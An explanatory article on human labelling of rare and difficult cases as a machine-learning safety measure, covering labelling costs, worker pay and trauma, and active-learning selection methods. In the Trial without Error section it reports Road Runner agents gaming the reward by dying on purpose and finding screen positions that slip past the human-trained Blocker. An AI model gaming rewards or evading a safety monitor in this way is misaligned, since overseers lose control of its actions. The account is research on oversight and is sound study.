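# Human labelling of rare and difficult examples as a safety measure for machine learning

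## Why would human labels on rare and difficult cases make a model safer?

Human labelling of rare and difficult examples is a proposed safety measure for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The proposal is to have people judge the kinds of case that seldom occur in a model's data and the cases it tends to get wrong. A person either supplies the right answer for the model to learn from or decides the case in the model's place. This matters most in uses such as diagnosis or driving, where one wrong output can injure someone.

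### What training on an average leaves out

In supervised learning, developers begin with a set of examples and a label for each. The label is the answer that a person, or sometimes another system, has attached to the example: a chest X-ray, say, with the label "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no pneumothorax". The developers choose a loss function, which scores how far the model's answer lies from the label. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so as to make the average loss small. For a model $h$, a loss function $L$ and $m$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, that average is

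$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

and statisticians call it the empirical risk. It stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over all the cases the model could meet, which nobody can compute because nobody knows their full distribution. If the examples come from that same distribution and there are enough of them, the empirical risk comes close to the true one.

Each example carries the same weight, $1/m$, however harmful an error on it would be. Suppose a model faces 10,000 cases, of which 100 belong to a rare kind. It gets 30% of the rare cases wrong and 1% of the others, which makes 30 + 99 = 129 errors and an accuracy of 98.7%. Halving the errors on the rare kind removes 15 of them and raises accuracy by 0.15 points. Reducing the error rate on common cases from 1% to about 0.85% would raise accuracy by the same amount. The formula treats these two improvements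 as equal, even if an error on the rare kind is a missed cancer and an error on the common kind is an unnecessary second look.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, study a model that plans walking routes through city streets. They write the average risk as $R(f) = \sum_z p(z)\, r_f(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the share of cases that show pattern $z$ and $r_f(z)$ is the mean error of model $f$ on that pattern. When $p(z)$ is small, $r_f(z)$ can be very large and barely affect the average risk.

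For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist label subsets of cases that the original labels had lumped together. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures in the test set but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were 6% of the total. A model for pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A chest drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, and about 80% of the positive cases had one, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated.

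Newer work finds the same gap. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues trained a standard classifier on chest X-rays, and it scored a respectable 0.611 on a summary measure of ranking quality. When they turned its scores into yes-or-no decisions, it missed 66.5% of the rare findings that were present. That figure rests on only 56 positive findings, with a confidence interval of 51% to 82%, but the same kind of model missed 86% of the 2,889 rare positives in a second collection. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that public leaderboards for language models rarely break scores down by subgroup.

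None of this proves that more labels are the solution. Pham and colleagues lowered the score at which one of their models flags a rare finding, without adding labels or retraining it. Its misses fell from 47% to 27%, but flagged rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. Most of the additional flags were presumably false alarms, which somebody has to read. Some of the harm in rare cases therefore comes from where developers set the threshold, which more labels alone would not change.

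### Rare, difficult and ambiguous examples

People often confuse rare, difficult and ambiguous examples. An example is rare if its kind seldom occurs in the data. It is difficult if the model, the labeller or both tend to get it wrong. It is ambiguous if competent, careful people disagree about the answer, so more effort may not yield one right label.

Rare examples are not always difficult. In a collection of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal hardware in the body made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model separated them from normal images almost perfectly (AUC 0.98, against 0.91 overall). Degenerative joint disease was common but difficult, making up 43% of the abnormal cases with an AUC of 0.76. Part of the difficulty came from the labels, because the original labellers had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Sometimes a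 condition is so rare that its difficulty is unknown. The smaller test set of Pham and colleagues had three cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

Xia and colleagues measured rarity and difficulty separately. They called a street scene rare if its combination of objects and movements was among the 5% most unusual, and hard if the model's planned path was among the worst 3% on either of two error measures. About 24% of the hard scenes were rare, and about 14% of the rare scenes were hard. These percentages should be almost equal, because the stated sizes of the two sets are. By either figure, rare scenes are hard more often than chance would predict. But most hard scenes are not rare, so a programme that collects only rare cases will miss most of the model's worst errors.

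Skin lesions are a clear example of ambiguity. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks on magnified photographs of skin and picked out images that all the network designs misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of practice, then judged 190 of those images and 80 control images that the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement), was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Agreement among the dermatologists, on a related measure, fell from 0.456 to 0.275.

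Some caution is needed because blur or other poor quality made 18 of the 270 images hard to judge, and any wrong reference labels would tend to collect in the group that every network "misclassified". But the drop in agreement among the doctors does not depend on the reference labels. One more dermatologist's opinion on an image in that group would add little.

A mislabelled example can look much like a rare one. Where the data contain only a few examples and their labels conflict, the data alone cannot show whether the odd one out is a mistake or a useful exception, according to the 2024 survey *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, noted that common difficulty scores give similar values to rare, complex and mislabelled examples. They trained a model on half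 of a dataset, continued training it on the other half, and tracked which of the earlier examples it began to get wrong. The model forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly, and retained the complex ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly separates labeller disagreement caused by error, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, from disagreement that reflects real ambiguity in the task.

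### Which uncertainty labels can reduce

Labels help only with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the model has learned everything its inputs can reveal. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define the aleatoric part as $\mathrm{Var}(Y|x)$, the spread of true outcomes $Y$ among cases with identical inputs $x$, and count everything else as epistemic.

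A kind of lesion might look the same in every photograph and be malignant in 70% of patients. A model trained on three labelled examples, two of them benign, may call all such lesions benign and be wrong 70% of the time. After three hundred labels, it will almost certainly call them malignant and be wrong 30% of the time. The additional labels remove 40 percentage points of error, but no number of labels can remove the other 30, because the photograph doesn't show which lesions are malignant. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls the removable part the regret, defined as the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor.

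Whether uncertainty about a case comes from chance or from missing information depends on what the developers measure. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who sees only the table but would be predictable to someone who knew every force on the die. Similarly, a lesion that is ambiguous in a photograph may have a definite diagnosis that a tissue sample would reveal. To resolve such a case, developers need more information about the patient rather than more people looking at the photograph.

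*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives some evidence that better information would settle some disagreements between labellers. It studied 29,511 cases in which physicians graded a model's answer against a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Missing context or unclear phrasing in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). Even the missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement in that dataset has no known cause.

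The main argument for labelling rare cases is that a model's epistemic uncertainty is usually highest on them, because it has seen few of them. The argument is much weaker for ambiguous cases. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while labelling examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

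### Varshney and Alemzadeh's account of safety

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, set out the proposal in its present wording in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) and developed it with Homa Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016). They adopted Möller and Hansson's definition from safety engineering, in which safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as harmful only if the loss to people exceeds some threshold, so a badly chosen advertisement is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty applies when they are unknown or only partly known.

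Minimising empirical risk deals with the first half of that definition and leaves out the second. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons:

- The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, and the developers may have no way to find out how it differs.
- Even when the distribution is right, whole regions of possible inputs may hold no examples because such inputs are improbable. The model's output there depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its form about how patterns continue where data stop.
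- An average is a promise about large numbers. A diagnostic model that a clinic uses on a handful of patients can do far worse on those patients than its expected loss suggests.

They then carry over four families of strategy from engineering.

| Family | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; no inputs without a causal link to the outcome |
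| Safety reserves | A beam stronger than its expected load | Training against the worst plausible distribution, not only the expected one |
| Safe fail | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Careful interface design; open code and data |

Human labelling of difficult or rare examples is a form of safe fail. The usual mechanism is the reject option, where the model gives no answer when its confidence is low. Confidence is usually measured as distance from the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this measure where training examples are plentiful, because a case near the boundary there resembles examples of both classes. Where there are no examples, inductive bias alone determines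 the boundary, so distance from it means very little. An input unlike anything in the training data can be far from the boundary, and the model will then appear confident about it. Their advice for a rare combination of features is therefore to "always go for manual examination", whatever the confidence score.

Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM, which wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months so that it could try to keep them, for instance by raising their pay. The data might contain only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. A model would still make a prediction for this person, but without data on similar people to support it. The project sent such cases to manual inspection. Varshney and Alemzadeh give no figures on whether the inspectors predicted resignations better than the model. An inspector who has never met such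 an employee may also lack the relevant knowledge, but can at least go and ask.

### Two routes from a human label to safety

The paper's abstract refers to "human involvement for labeling difficult or rare examples", which sounds like preparing training data. In the body, however, an operator examines a case while the system is in use and supplies the prediction by hand. Most later work on labelling such cases has been about training data. The two practices share a name and much of their justification, but they work differently.

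When a person decides a case while the system is in use, their answer replaces the model's. The model doesn't change, so the next similar case will need a person again. Safety improves if the system picks out the right cases, if the person is right more often than the model on those cases, and if the person has time to decide. Varshney and Alemzadeh concede that a system that acts within milliseconds has no time to consult a person and can only stop in some orderly way.

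Training a model on a case that a person has labelled can improve how it handles similar cases later, without a human present. But it can also make the model worse on other cases. When Xia and colleagues trained their navigation model further on scenes that were hard for it, its average distance from the reference path fell from 0.286 to 0.230 metres on hard test scenes but rose from 0.094 to 0.121 metres over the whole test set. Training on a mixture of hard and random scenes gave 0.217 metres on the hard scenes and 0.093 metres overall. An automated pipeline produced the labels, so the result concerns the choice of cases, not the skill of human labellers.

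The best cases to send to a person while a system is in operation may be poor ones to label for training. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on image collections in which many people had labelled each picture, which let them estimate the regret directly. To avoid reducible errors, a system should hand over the cases with the highest regret. But when regret was used to choose which pictures to label next, a process known as active learning, it did worse than ordinary uncertainty scores, and on most of the collections it did about as well as random choice or worse. One reason is that labelling a very unusual case may correct a large error there but improve almost nothing else. The benchmarks score the retrained model by its average performance, so even completely fixing a rare failure would barely raise its score.

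## How much human work does a rare case cost, and who bears it?

People who label cases at random spend almost all their time on common ones. If a kind of case has prevalence $p$, meaning that it makes up a share $p$ of all cases, then $n$ random labels contain $np$ examples of it on average. To collect $k$ examples, labellers therefore need about

$$n = \frac{k}{p}$$

labels. Take a finding that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 scans. Collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 labels, and 99,900 of them go to scans without the finding. At 30 seconds a scan, that is 833 hours of work. The real total varies with luck, though not by much: the standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{k}/p$, or 10,000 labels in this case.

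The number of examples needed, $k$, depends on what they are for. With only 56 rare findings to test on, Pham and colleagues could estimate their chest X-ray classifier's miss rate only to within about 15 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take around 340. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, people would have to label about 340,000 random scans to find that many. For training, the number depends on how complicated the kind of case is. In an experiment with video games, a classifier learned a very simple visual rule from about a hundred examples.

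### The *Trial without Error* experiment

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward that follows. This is a safety problem because an agent usually learns to avoid a disaster only by causing it, or something close to it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to solve this problem with human labels. As the agent played an Atari game, a person checked each action before it took effect and blocked any that would be catastrophic. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty.

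Each decision to block or allow an action was also a label. After about four hours, the researchers used these labels to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person. The researchers had slowed the game down for the human overseer, and now ran it at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. They also set the Blocker's threshold low to keep its false-negative rate, the share of catastrophes it lets through, very low, even though it would then block many harmless actions.

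Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer with no skill at the game could prevent any of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment. Some driving accidents can also be prevented at the last moment, but others become unavoidable well before the crash.

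In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents absent from its training data, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Penalties alone did not eliminate catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked from causing one after the human stopped watching. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic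 action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. Storing the human labels in a separate classifier avoids the problem, because the agent's training can't overwrite them.

Road Runner was harder. Agents in this game are known to learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they score more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably did not detect the danger because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

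The researchers looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. Retraining can change a network's performance by chance, so the corrected labels may not explain the whole improvement. But if they explain even half of it, those were probably the most valuable 20 minutes in the experiment. The final rate was still one death per 10,000 frames, while the goal was zero deaths.

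### Labelling gets more expensive as the system gets safer

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the human oversight cost. The time $C$ that a person spends is the average time per label multiplied by the number of observations. That number is the ratio $\rho$ of all observations to catastrophic ones, multiplied by the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs to see:

$$C = t_{human} \times N_{all} = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat}$$

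This is the $k/p$ rule multiplied by the time per observation, since $N_{cat}$ is $k$ and $\rho$ is $1/p$. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The total was therefore $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936$ seconds, or a little over four hours.

The ratio was this low because the untrained agent kept moving its paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Once it had learned to stay away, after about 200,000 frames, the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 catastrophes would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120$ seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 67 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week.

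The same thing happens when dangerous situations are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with a ledge it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the human work would take a year or more. It would take about two and a half years of continuous watching at the speed of the Pong overseer. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments in its current form.

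The time per label is the hardest of the formula's three factors to reduce, because a person can hardly judge anything in under a tenth of a second. Most proposals therefore aim to lower $\rho$ by steering the human towards likely catastrophes, or to lower $N_{cat}$ with classifiers that learn from fewer examples. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed a different weakness, the restriction to catastrophes that can be avoided at the last moment. Their system simulates several steps ahead and consults a group of Blockers about each one, so it can turn away earlier. They reported fewer catastrophes than with the comparison methods on five simulated control tasks. The Blockers still need a person or an explicit rule to mark which states are dangerous.

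### The cost of ruling a failure out

Developers may also want evidence that a system almost never makes a particular dangerous error. Gathering it takes many labels, even if the system makes no errors during the test.

Suppose that the system fails on a share $q$ of cases. The chance that $n$ random cases contain no failure is $(1-q)^n$. If people check $n$ cases and find no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

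$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is very close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, people must check about 300,000 random cases and find no failures. This estimate comes from the rule of three in statistics. At 30 seconds per case, the checking takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

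Some of the calculation's assumptions are demanding. It assumes that the checkers find no failures. If they find even one, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and they need about 474,000 cases to support the same claim. It also assumes that they recognise every failure. If they miss 30% of failures, the required number grows from 300,000 to about 430,000. The result applies only to the model they tested, so if the developers retrain it, the checkers strictly speaking have to start again.

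The test cases must also be a random sample of those that the system will meet in use. In Road Runner, the agent rarely died during its first 16 million frames, so a test on those frames would have given a reassuring bound. That bound would no longer have applied once the agent found its new way to die. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as effectively searching for inputs that fool the Blocker. People who try to get around a filter search for such inputs deliberately.

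Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies to the average over all cases, which can hide failures on rare kinds. If a kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 30 of them. If none of those 30 fails, we can conclude only that the failure rate on that kind is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, people would have to check 3,000 cases of that kind without finding a failure, and finding that many at random would take 30 million labels.

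### What labellers earn

A label can cost a few cents or several dollars, depending on who provides it. The hiring and payroll company Deel counted more than 70,000 people training AI systems at over 600 organisations. According to Deel's 2025 figures, reported in ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 30% of these workers earned $15 to $20 an hour for annotation, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned more than $100 for particular expertise.

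Experts cost much more. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, said it paid an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. It offered $50 an hour to "generalists" who check AI output for errors and up to $350 to people with psychiatry expertise. In September 2026, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* put Mercor's average at $111 and its advertised range for doctors at $110 to $250. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cited a Bloomberg report that civil rights attorneys were offered up to $400 an hour.

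These are mostly advertised rates or companies' own averages, and workers may receive less. Dagens PS also reported that a company was recruiting Swedish-speaking labellers by promising at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Even advertised rates differ widely for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared the median rates that platforms offered for roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the platforms' medians ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

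The table below combines some of these wages with the label counts above. It assumes 30 seconds per label, which is optimistic for a difficult medical image, and leaves out the recruiting company's fee and any second opinion.

| Task | Random labels | Hours | At $15 an hour | At $105 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 100 examples of a kind that makes up 1 in 100 cases | 10,000 | 83 | $1,250 | $8,750 | $20,800 |
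| Collect 100 examples, 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 833 | $12,500 | $87,500 | $208,000 |
| Collect 100 examples, 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | $125,000 | $875,000 | $2.1 million |
| Show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,500 | $37,500 | $262,500 | $625,000 |

A large AI developer could afford any one of these sums, but each covers only one kind of rare case, and a system used in medicine or on the road may face hundreds of kinds. Developers may also be unable to find enough experts. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that AI developers wanted three to four times as many experts as his company could supply.

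Partly for this reason, developers now pay many experts to write cases instead of sifting through random ones. A doctor or lawyer invents a problem hard enough to make the model fail, then corrects its answer. But as with the Pong agent, failures become harder to find as the model improves. Dagens PS reported that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for the data company Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve within two years. He then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later.

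### Pay that discourages slow work

Difficult cases usually take longer to judge, and some labelling platforms allegedly penalise workers for the extra time. Much of the evidence concerns the data-labelling company Scale AI and its platform Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte* reported that Outlier workers had 20 minutes for a task at $20 an hour, and that their pay halved if they took longer. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reported that Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the research collective DiPLab, found that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone who worked all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes per task.

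Scale AI rejected the privacy complaints that revealed these details. In a statement reported in Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, it said that workers know their rate before they accept a task and that rates reflect skills, project details and location. But a former worker, Steve McKinney, had similarly alleged in a California lawsuit in December 2024 that the company docked workers' pay when a task ran over its time estimate. He argued that Scale should have treated him and others as employees, with a right to the minimum wage and overtime. The company denied liability but agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such disputes.

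If these accounts are right, a labeller who stops to think about an unusual case loses money, even though those are the cases the developer wants judged with care. Nobody has shown how many labelling errors such pay rules cause, but the 20 minutes of corrections in Road Runner suggest that a few wrong labels can matter a lot.

### Harm to people who label violent material

Some rare cases are distressing. To train or check a filter for child abuse, torture or suicide content, somebody has to view examples of it. Most of the evidence on how this affects people comes from content moderators, who decide whether a post stays on a platform. Their task differs from labelling training data, but they often view the same material.

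Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored more than 4 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had worse symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

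The high response rate makes the survey more informative than an earlier one with anonymous volunteers, in which 35% had moderate to severe distress. People harmed by the job may have been keener to answer the earlier survey. But Spence and DeMarco surveyed people at a single point in time and had no comparison group from other jobs, so they could not measure how much of the distress came from moderating. The survey would also have missed anyone who had already left because of the work. However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

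Employers often answer complaints by pointing to the counselling they provide. In the survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their distress and general wellbeing did not differ significantly from those of other moderators. Moderators who worried about the confidentiality of these services were worse off on all three measures.

The evidence is thinner for people who label training data. Ryan (2026) argues in *Trauma behind the algorithm* that the work is deeply traumatic for both annotators and moderators, but offers a philosophical analysis of their experience and gives no rates of illness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) extends the concern to red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it. Unlike moderators, red-teamers must think up the disturbing material themselves before they review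 it.

In January 2025, six Outlier workers sued Scale AI on behalf of a group of more than 100. They said they had reviewed and responded to material about suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children, that some of them had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and that they never received the counselling they had been promised, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*. Scale AI disputed the suit. Its spokesperson called training models to prevent harmful content "critical to the safe development of AI" and said the company takes no projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

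Workers also complain that they can't tell in advance what a task will contain. A doctoral student quoted in Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* had been told to expect no nudity or gore, but then received pornographic audio to transcribe. A source familiar with the company's operations replied that workers need not engage with material that makes them uncomfortable. That option protects workers less when they learn what a task contains only after opening it.

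The largest legal dispute is in Kenya, where the outsourcing firm Sama employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts for Meta between 2019 and 2023. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in 2022, and about 185 others followed in 2023. They described watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, for hours and without enough access to counsellors. The group is seeking $1.6 billion, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta has said it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard and to provide trained practitioners on site.

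A central issue is whether Meta is answerable for people it did not employ. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and was not the moderators' direct employer. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal in Nairobi decided that the cases could go ahead, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported, but it did not decide whether the moderators' claims were true. The group's case was still before the labour court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Elsewhere, TikTok settled with a moderator who alleged psychological harm, though Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) did not give the terms.

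Sama stopped moderating for Meta but continued to provide services such as data labelling. In April 2026, it gave layoff notices to 1,108 people after Meta ended a major contract with its Nairobi office, AP reported. In November, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for affected data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argued that the current model leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

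Better ways of finding rare cases would reduce the hours and the wages, but not the number of violent examples that people have to see. If 1 post in 1,000 is violent and a developer needs 100 such posts, labellers who read posts at random will see them over 833 hours. If a filter raises the share of violent posts to half, they will see the same 100 in less than two hours. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* describes a recent project in which a language model sorted through 32,701 online posts and comments and picked out 196 likely examples of harmful suicide content for medical experts to label in the first of three rounds. The researchers chose this method partly to reduce the experts' mental strain. It saved them a great deal of reading, but nearly everything they read in that round was likely to be harmful. Spence and DeMarco's finding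 about daily exposure is a reason to spread such work over more days or more people, although they did not test whether the same amount of material does less harm at a slower pace.

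## How are the cases worth labelling found?

Random labelling finds few rare cases, so developers usually let the model help choose. The standard procedure is active learning, which starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples and then repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Run the model on the pool and score each example for how useful its label is likely to be.
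3. Send the highest-scoring examples to people, up to the budget for that round.
4. Add the new labels to the labelled set and return to step 1.

The developers stop when the money runs out or the model stops improving. Most research is about the score in step 2, and every commonly used score misses some kinds of case.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The most popular rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least sure about. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

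$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th possible answer for example $x$. Suppose a filter gives one post a 60% chance of being a violent threat and another a 2% chance. The first post's entropy is $-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) = 0.97$ bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. The second post's entropy is 0.14 bits. A labeller therefore sees the first post, and the second stays in the pool. If the second is a threat written in slang that was not in the filter's training data, the rule will keep leaving it unlabelled, because the filter gives the wrong answer a high probability. The rule also uses labels on ambiguous cases.

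Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and pick the examples on which they disagree. If model $j$ gives an example the score $s_j$ and the average of the $N$ scores is $\bar{s}$, the disagreement is the variance

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

If five models all give an example a score of 0.5, they are as uncertain as they can be, but their disagreement is zero. If they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance, which measures their disagreement, is 0.128. Such disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer and the models learned different ones, which a label for the example could correct. Selecting examples by disagreement misses those that all the models get wrong in the same way, and models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps.

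In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to choose which photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses experts should check for broken safety rules. They reported performance similar to full training with over 65% less labelling. But they had collected the photographs by keyword search, with about as many violations as compliant scenes in each category, so the reduction shows little about rare hazards.

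### Diversity

The highest-scoring examples in a round are often near-copies of each other, such as consecutive frames of one video. Diversity rules avoid choosing near-copies by spreading the choices across the feature space, in which a neural network represents each input as a list of numbers and inputs it treats as similar are close together. One such rule, CORESET, picks examples so that everything in the pool lies near a chosen one.

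Covering the space evenly does not guarantee that every rare kind gets labels, as *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) points out. A rare lesion that the network places among thousands of harmless moles is no more likely to be picked for labelling than they are. Making each batch diverse also doesn't prevent it from repeating earlier batches. *SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) noted that even a leading method of the time could pick examples much like those from earlier rounds.

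### Low density: rare vehicles at Waymo

A more direct way to find rare examples is to look in sparsely populated parts of the feature space. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues tried this at the self-driving car company Waymo in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). Their detector, which draws a three-dimensional box around each vehicle in laser-scanner data, worked well on ordinary cars but much worse on large or oddly shaped vehicles. Both kinds had the same label, "vehicle", so counting labels could not reveal which vehicles were rare.

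The researchers trained the detector on a fully labelled 10% of the scenes and treated the rest as unlabelled. They took the detector's features for each object it found and trained a normalising flow on them. This is a network that learns a reversible transformation from complicated data $x$ to a simple bell-shaped cloud of points $z$. The density at any point then follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{dz}{dx} \right|$$

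The first term is the density of the simple cloud at $z$. The second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around that point. An object's rarity score is $-\log p(x)$, so a lower density gives a higher score.

Jiang and colleagues also separated rare objects from hard ones. A car that is mostly hidden behind a bus is hard to detect because the scanner barely sees it, however many such cars people label. They took the objects on which five detectors disagreed and discarded any with 200 or fewer laser points or at a distance of 50 metres or more. To compare the rules, they let each one choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the unlabelled total, where a track is one object followed through a scene. They then counted the vehicles longer than 7 metres:

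| Selection rule | Share of large vehicles among chosen tracks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, with hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, with hard objects removed | 31.9% |

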